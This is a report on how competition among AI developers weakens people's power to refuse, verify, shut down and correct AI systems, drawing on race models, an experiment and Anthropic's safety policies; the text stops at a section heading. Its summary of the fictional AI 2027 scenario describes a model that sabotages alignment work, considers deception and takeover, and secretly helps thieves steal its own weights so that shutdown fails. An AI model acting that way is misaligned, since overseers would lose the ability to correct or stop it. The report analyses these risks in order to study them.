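# How competition affects AI developers' willingness to keep the power to refuse, check, shut down and correct their systems

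## The four options and what it costs to keep them

Competition between AI developers affects how much control people keep over AI systems. Companies that train the most capable models compete for customers, investors and staff. Governments compete for economic and strategic advantage, and armed forces for an advantage in war. Many researchers worry that this competition rewards speed over caution, leading developers to release systems before they finish testing them, or to rely on systems so heavily that switching them off would be too damaging. Others reply that customers prefer systems they can control, or that a careful developer protects human control best by staying ahead of careless ones.

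The dispute is about four options people have with any AI system: they can refuse to build or use it, verify that it is safe, shut it down, or correct it. Model refusal, where a chatbot declines a request, is a separate matter.

Refusal is a decision by people not to build, supply, deploy or use a system, or not to follow its recommendations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused a term that would have let the US government use them for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

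Verification means checking a system's safety before relying on it. Developers usually do this with tests, but they can also give outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes embedded evaluators with access like an employee's and reports that his company has begun working with some.

Shutdown means stopping a system. When a model runs on known machines, the operator can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or turn off the hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that this is often an effective safeguard.

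Correction means retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system after someone finds a fault in it. It does not undo what the system has already done. If a company learns that its coding model has been writing insecure software, for example, correcting the model will not repair the software that customers already run.

### Where the options apply

People use these options at several levels. The smallest is a single task, such as one a user gives to an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps). The next levels are the deployed model, which many people use at once, and the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The largest is a programme, such as a company's effort to build ever more capable models or a state's effort to build autonomous weapons.

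| Level | Refusal | Verification | Shutdown | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single task | A user rejects an agent's request to delete a database | The user reads the command before approving it | The user interrupts the agent midway | An operator removes the tool that the agent misused |
| Deployed model | A developer declines to sell to a customer | Testers look for dangerous capabilities before release | The developer takes the model offline | The developer retrains or restricts the model |
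| Training run | A developer declines to start the run | Staff check security and alignment before starting | Staff halt the run | Staff return to an earlier saved version and change the training |
| Whole programme | A government declines to pursue a kind of weapon | Outside evaluators examine the programme's practices | The government ends the programme | The government redesigns the programme after a fault appears |

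Control at one level does not guarantee control at the next. A user who can reject any command has no say over whether the developer trains a successor, and a developer that can cancel a training run may be unable to stop copies of an older model on other people's machines.

### How developers lose an option

A developer may give up an option openly. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay on techtrenches.dev, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with a set of published goals in February 2026. Anthropic explained the change publicly. The company gave up a commitment that outsiders could have held it to, but it kept its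 practical ability to pause and delayed a training run later that year.

An option can also survive on paper while becoming impractical to use. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but has no workable alternative to it. A hospital that let its manual scheduling lapse would be in this position, because it could switch off its AI scheduler but would have no other workable way to schedule. Growing dependence on AI is one cause, and pressure inside a company is another. In the cases that *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares, competition was associated with more urgent deployment and fewer chances to escalate concerns, even where the organisation had publicly committed itself to responsible AI. A handful of cases cannot establish that competition was the cause, but they suggest that the existence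 of an ethics board is weak evidence of its influence.

Some options never existed because nobody built them. An operator cannot return to a state that nobody saved or fall back on a manual process that nobody designed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which discusses when companies should adopt AI, cites a view from finance that an option is real only if its holder has a credible right to use it, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision still to make later. A plan to "stop if it becomes dangerous" fails that test if it specifies neither who can stop the system nor what sign would prompt them to do so. Plans of this kind were weak in 2025. In a summer 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, no developer scored above a D for its planning against existential risks (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).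 The grades are more than a year old.

### What makes an effect irreversible

An irreversible effect is a result that stopping or correcting the system afterwards cannot undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public message fails the last condition even if its sender deletes it, because its readers may remember it.

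Irreversible actions are fairly common. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools that agents use into five classes. They put 203 tools above the lowest class, including 115 in the highest, where a full undo is least likely. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's suggestions, 75 kept their rating, 67 were rated harder to undo and six were rated easier.

The same conditions apply to larger events. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer can repair the breach and retrain its own copy, but it cannot recall the stolen one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed, because failure to recover by some date does not show that the loss is permanent.

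Which options matter most depends on whether the harm can be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far the damage spreads. An operator can lower it by catching harmful actions, undoing their effects, or removing the system's ability to do the harm. When the harm is irreversible, the first two measures cannot replace the third. Of the four options in this report, shutdown and correction then lose much of their value, and people must rely mainly on refusal, using verification to decide when to refuse. Grey and Segerie point out that in the extreme case, an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to learn from the mistake.

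Economists have a related reason for waiting. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts a 1974 result by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value that a one-off comparison of expected gains leaves out. That value depends on learning something in the meantime. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, since a developer or state that waits may lose a lead it can never regain.

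### The costs, and who bears them

Keeping an option takes time. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

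Keeping these options also takes engineering work that could otherwise go toward making the next model more capable. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Lost revenue is harder to measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, but this is a chief executive's account of his own company. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus is better evidence, because a company has legal reasons to be careful in what it tells investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

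Finally, a system under tight control may do less. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how often a safety gate would have paused to ask a person for approval. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the gate would always have asked for approval before that action. A simpler rule would have done so in 18. But the gate would also have made 1,904 requests over 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. The simpler rule would have interrupted almost as often, with 1,895 requests. Someone who adopts an agent to save time will notice each interruption, and may start approving requests without reading them.

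The developer's owners and staff bear much of this, but customers also wait longer for the product, and the public waits longer for any benefits it would bring. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to release AI systems to the public, therefore subtracts both a yearly loss from delay and the harm that builds up before release from the benefits of holding a system back. Skipping the safeguard may harm people who never dealt with the company.

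### How rivalry changes the sum

Companies compete for sales, talent and investment. States compete for economic strength and for a lead that others cannot close. Militaries compete to act faster and hit harder than an enemy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses one definition for both developers and "state-like actors", in which they develop and deploy AI rapidly for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. But a company that falls behind may lose its market, while a military may lose a war. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine commanders who accept a 10% chance of human extinction because they put the chance of defeat without the new weapon at 99%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how having a rival can make a risk seem reasonable when nobody would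 otherwise take it.

Suppose a developer has finished a system with a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would cause harm of 1,000 (in any unit) if the system were released. A two-month check would certainly find the fault if it exists, and the developer would then fix it, so the check prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the delay costs the developer 20, the check is worth doing, with a net gain of 80. But if a rival is about to launch a similar product and the delay would cost 120 in lost customers, the check produces a net loss of 20, even though the fault is as likely and as harmful as before.

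So far, the developer has borne all the harm. Suppose it bears only 30%, through lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. The developer's own saving from the check then falls to 30.

| Cost of two months' delay | Developer bears all the harm (saving 100) | Developer bears 30% (saving 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Gains 80: does the check | Gains 10: does the check |
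| 50 | Gains 50: does the check | Loses 20: skips it |
| 120 | Loses 20: skips it | Loses 90: skips it |

At any delay cost between 30 and 100, the developer skips a check that would leave society as a whole better off, because it doesn't count external harm, which falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts. Society might want the check even at a delay cost of 120. Customers who go to a rival are a loss to the developer but still get a product, so part of the 120 is not a loss to society. That reasoning fails if the rival's product is just as dangerous.

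The example also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could correct the system after release and hold the damage to 100, checking first would save only 0.1 × 100 = 10, and it would make sense to release now and repair later. Software companies have long worked this way. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a Microsoft executive who wrote in an internal email, during the company's rush to put AI in its search engine, that it would be a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He was right about many faults, but it is hard to know in advance which ones can be fixed later, and the check is meant to find that out.

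External harm is familiar from older industries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Ford, under pressure from imports, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. A jury held Ford liable only after people had died. With AI, the share of harm that goes uncompensated could be larger. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which partly addresses this problem. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. This duty gives its directors a reason to consider harm to strangers, but it does not make the company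 pay for that harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making developers legally liable for more of the damage. In the example, raising the developer's share from 30% to 100% would lead it to run the check if delay costs 50. If delay costs 120, the developer would skip the check even if it expected to pay for all the damage. It would then run the check only if delay cost less, for instance because its rival had to wait too.

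## The argument that competition wears the options away

When a developer skips a safety check to launch sooner, its rival has a stronger reason to skip its own check, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Researchers who worry about an AI race think this process can leave every developer less careful than any of them would like. A race here means a contest in which the reward for being first or ahead is large enough to change how much risk the contestants accept.

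The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competition between developers and states among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by late 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards in place, their average fell to between 5% and 10%. These estimates are personal judgements that nobody can yet check against a record of real cases.

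Some employees of the competing companies agree with this argument. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

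### Two teams and a lead

The reasoning is clearest in a small mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems are never used.

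Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader would like to choose total safety and still win. But the follower can overtake by taking fewer precautions, and to do so it must set its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. The follower therefore compares two results:

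- If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e.
- If it overtakes, it expects slightly less than s − Δ, which is the chance that its own, less careful AI works.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead (Δ) divided by the enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

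With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower would overtake. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

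Both teams in this example know exactly how large the risk is, and neither thinks any outcome is worse than a disaster. The leader accepts a 60% risk anyway, because if it were any more careful, it would lose to a team that is even less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

### More teams and more information

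Armstrong and colleagues then varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and solved each case for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When µ is large, differences in capability matter far more than anything a team can gain by cutting precautions, but when µ is close to 0, cutting precautions decides the race, and every team ends up taking no precautions.

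Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of n teams has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team's own carelessness puts it at risk only if it wins, so this risk weighs less in its decisions as the field grows, while the advantage of moving slightly faster stays the same. When all capabilities are public, a larger field matters because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

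As an exception, adding teams can slightly lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The researchers were surprised to find that the race is never safer when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows nothing chooses a level of safety that suits an average position. Once it learns that a rival is close, it has a specific reason to cut safety. When enmity and µ are both low, though, the race is safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

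This result is about knowing who is ahead. The model includes no inspections or agreements, so it gives no reason to hide information about whether a rival is keeping its safety promises.

### Short races and long ones

In the Armstrong model, developers compete only for a single prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds the money that real developers earn along the way. In its model, developers advance through many rounds towards a final prize and share a smaller income in each round. Safe developers move at speed 1, and their precautions reduce their income. Unsafe developers move faster, for example at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

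When the final prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, whether the group does better with everyone safe depends on how many times faster unsafe development is, v, and its chance of disaster, p. If everyone develops unsafely, they reach the prize v times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better with everyone safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, that is true whenever the chance of disaster is above 33%.

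An individual developer faces a different comparison. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, sooner in both cases but with a risk of disaster. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safe development has the higher expected payoff only when 1/2 is greater than v(1 − p) × 3/2, where v is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development and p is the risk of disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the risk must be above 78%.

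Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would do better if everyone developed safely, but they end up developing unsafely. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Above 78%, self-interest is enough to keep developers careful. Below 33%, fast development is better for the whole group, so forcing developers to slow down would make them worse off. The dilemma zone grows when more teams compete, because a large group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. The zone doesn't shrink if the developers share the damage from a disaster.

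If the final prize is far away, the income from each round matters more and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are too cautious and the group would gain from more risk-taking. So it matters whether AI developers are in a short race or a long one. They already earn a great deal from the models they sell, which makes the race look long. But a company or government that expects an AI system to bring a decisive advantage within a few years will act as if the race were short.

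The lower threshold of 33% is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. Including harm to others would reduce it, perhaps to almost zero for an irreversible disaster affecting millions of people. This would widen the range of risks in which developers' interests conflict with everyone else's.

### How the pressure reaches each option

These models combine all precautions into one number or one choice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe in more detail how competition changes what companies do, and their account suggests that it could wear away each of the four options in a different way.

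A developer is less willing to refuse to build a system when it believes that someone else will build it anyway. If a rival will sell the same product next month, declining to sell it costs the developer money and may protect nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even companies founded to be careful get drawn into the competition. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be free of the need to make money. In 2019 it adopted a structure that allowed investors a limited profit, because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff later left to found Anthropic, which also came to see selling products as necessary.

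Verification weakens because a company can shorten its tests without anyone noticing a difference at first. A serious fault that a longer test would have found goes unnoticed until it causes harm. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race was starting that day. Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how Boeing, hurrying to compete with Airbus, brought out a more fuel-efficient aircraft without adequately testing a new flight-control system or training pilots to handle it. Two crashes only months apart killed 346 people.

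Shutting a system down becomes harder long before anyone considers doing it. A company that automates its customer service because its competitors have, and then dismisses the staff who did the work, loses its fallback, like the hospital that let its manual scheduling lapse. Its managers may be thinking about wages and never discuss whether they could stop the system later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same difficulty on a larger scale if AI systems come to run power grids or parts of the internet, where many people would object to an interruption.

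Competition can lead a company to put its next product ahead of correcting the current one. Retraining a model takes computing power and skilled staff, and a company in a race wants both for the next model. Adding a filter or a warning is quicker. That may be sensible for a small fault, but a company that always does it will accumulate faults it has never properly repaired. Developers also build new models from their most successful ones, so a fault can pass from one model to the next. Similar neglect built up at a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal before the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people. As the plant's profits fell, the company saved money on maintenance and staff training.

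Hendrycks and colleagues go further and compare the process to natural selection. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the features of successful ones, and some systems spread faster than others. These are the conditions for evolution. If systems with fewer restrictions are more useful to customers, they will spread, even if no developer ever decides to give up control. The comparison helps explain how an industry could drift somewhere nobody chose. It doesn't establish the direction of the drift, which depends on what customers and regulators reward. If they reward systems that are easy to control, those systems should spread instead.

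Hendrycks and colleagues chose industrial disasters that followed competition and did not count competitive companies that avoided accidents, which weakens the disasters as evidence. They also acknowledge that disasters happen without competition. The space race had largely faded when the *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986, and Chernobyl was a state-run plant with no foreign competitor. Competition is therefore one of several causes of carelessness.

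### The two branches of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows all four options under pressure at once. It follows an American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. It runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week.

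OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been sabotaging those tasks. Tools that examine the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking over. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back the older Agent-3 and use it to design a system that is less capable but easier to understand.

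OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The company also depends on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity and much of its daily work. Its chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, a form of correction chosen largely because it would let research continue at almost full speed.

The story then splits. In the race branch, OpenBrain keeps going, and its AI systems eventually kill all humans. In the slowdown branch, the company shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control. The writers prefer the decision to slow down, though they say they wouldn't recommend either branch as a plan. In July 2026 the group called instead for an international deal that would include a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

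AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes shutdown harder. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. The US president orders the company to stop every copy of Agent-4, but by then the model has secretly helped Chinese hackers steal its weights. Stopping OpenBrain's copies therefore doesn't stop copies run from the stolen weights.

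Neither story is evidence that events would go this way. The writers decided how far behind the rival was, how ambiguous the warning signs were and whether the model was really dangerous. They also say that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts when they published the first story, and that their median forecast is different. The scenario is useful for showing how a short lead and an unclear warning can work together. OpenBrain would have had time to investigate if its lead had been two years, and its leaders would have found it much harder to carry on if they had seen clear proof that Agent-4 was sabotaging its work.

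### An experiment with paired players

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants recruited online each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Afterwards, each could see the other's choice and how far ahead or behind they were.

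Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan for a known last round.

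The danger was a setback that could wipe out a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

Each pair's stakes can be calculated from the payoffs. The table uses nine rounds, the expected length of a game. The last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards.

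| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

In the 10% version, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so there was little conflict between speed and their shared interest. In the other versions, a pair lost heavily if both always chose Unsafe, but each player could gain a lot by being slightly less careful than the other. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds won the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, this would have raised a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

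Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe, and measured that attitude by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race.

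The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as the model had predicted. Players chose Unsafe significantly more often in this version than in the other two. But the comparison is weak, because the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players analysed in the 10% version, but only 24 of the 105 in the 60% version. When the researchers took nationality and other characteristics into account, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

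After finding no support for their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival had. In the two most detailed versions of the analysis, a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker in the model they had registered in advance for the question about risk attitudes, where it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057).

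The effect of falling behind is less certain than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This link was barely significant in one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly.

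Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation with four strategies, which reproduced the broad pattern of results. In the simulation, unsafe behaviour persisted because players copied each other's last move. The researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the good fit provides little independent support.

The experiment also cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival, because every participant had one. The researchers warn against reading the link between one player's choice and the other's next choice as cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game.

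Critics could also point out that a person gambling with £2 may be more careful when running a company. Defenders of the race argument can reasonably answer that a real developer has much more to lose but also much more to win. And participants carried the whole risk of a setback themselves, while an AI developer can pass much of the harm from a failure on to other people. If players chose Unsafe more than half the time when only their own earnings were at risk, developers might be more tempted when strangers would suffer much of the damage. The experiment did not test this argument about incentives, though.

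### Objections and replies

The most important assumption in all this work is that safety slows development. Both models assume this, and players in the experiment learned it from the rules. Some precautions may not have this drawback. A test that finds a fault early can save a developer from rebuilding its product later, and customers may pay more for a system they can control. Competition could encourage precautions like these.

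Defenders of the argument are concerned about precautions that slow developers down, such as long tests before release or a pause in training after a warning sign. They can accept that other precautions don't. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks shows that some precautions take time even for a company that wants to adopt them. The Armstrong model also includes cases in which racing does little harm. For example, if two teams know nothing about capabilities and skill matters enough, both choose total safety.

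A second objection is that the models leave out refusal. Every team in the Armstrong model must compete, but sometimes a team would do better to leave. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 expects a value of 0.4 from winning with a safety level of 0.4. If it left the race for good, the follower would have no rival and could choose total safety. The leader values the follower's success at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it would be better off leaving. With enmity of 0.25, it would prefer to stay, because winning would be worth 0.8 and leaving 0.75.

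This possibility weakens the claim that competitors are trapped, but only if the follower believes that the leader won't come back and no third team is ready to take the leader's place. Today's AI industry has several companies close to the front. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Such statements suit companies that want to carry on, so they are better evidence of what executives believe than of what would happen if one company stopped.

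Many steps also separate a skipped precaution from an irreversible catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. Competition might lead a company to shorten its tests, but the full tests might have found nothing. A fault might cause only local harm, or the company might repair it in time. The Armstrong model leaves out these steps and turns a lack of safety directly into a chance of disaster. Its 60% figure therefore results from the numbers chosen for the model and is not an estimate for real AI development.

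The evidence is thinnest on shutdown. In the Armstrong model, the winner finishes its system and chance then determines whether there is a disaster. In the experiment, a computer worked out the setback after the last round. Neither includes a point where someone sees a system behaving dangerously and has to decide whether to turn it off. That decision could go differently from a decision about testing, because a visible danger is harder to ignore than a possible one. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers become careful out of self-interest once the risk is high enough, and a clear warning could raise their estimate of the risk past that point.

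Defenders of the argument reply that warnings are rarely so clear. A developer might have only a few odd test results and a disagreement among its staff, while the harm to its business from switching off its best system would be obvious and immediate. If its rival's system showed similar signs, each company could also hope that the other would stop first.

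## The argument that no developer can hold back alone

Many people in the AI industry think that a developer that sees warning signs and stops alone could make the world less safe. They argue that if only the companies that worry about safety stop, the companies that worry least will build the most powerful systems. On this view, a developer should make any promise to hold back conditional on its rivals doing the same. Anthropic once promised to pause alone if necessary, and its policies since 2023 show how it came to accept this argument.

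### When stopping alone adds to the danger

Anthropic argues in its current safety framework, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards and the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

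A company that stops alone can raise or lower the danger, depending on how the companies' risks combine. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's system a 10% chance. If only the first system to be finished matters, and each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 7.5%, and it rises to 10% if the careful company stops. But if the world would use both systems, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 14.5%, and it falls to 10% if the careful company stops.

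A developer that drops its safeguards may add little to the risk of misuse if a rival's model is already unguarded, because a terrorist who can use that model gains little from a second one. But the developer still adds to the risk of losing control of an AI system, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make the developer's own system any safer.

The argument also requires a company to know that it is one of the careful ones. Every developer can believe this about itself, so all of them could use the argument to justify not holding back.

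### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) took nearly the opposite position in the first version of the policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next one.

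Anthropic planned to test a model during training each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, staff would stop training it. If it had already passed that level, they would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

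Anthropic said it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when judging how much danger a model added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it explained in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The one exception was an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI might help stop it, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

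METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped develop the idea of such policies, suggested a broader exception in 2023, which Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes. Under this exception, a developer could continue if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had tried every other way to prevent them. But it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

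### A wider exception

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, that Anthropic broadened its exception in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the exception applied if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe.

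Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the existing danger. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic could therefore now lower its own safeguards because of a rival's bad conduct, which the 2023 footnote had ruled out. But this exception was also in a footnote. In the main text, Anthropic still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It said it would pause the training of a more powerful model if security was not ready, and in some circumstances would withdraw a model or delete its weights. A reader could easily conclude that the company had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

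### What version 3.0 changed

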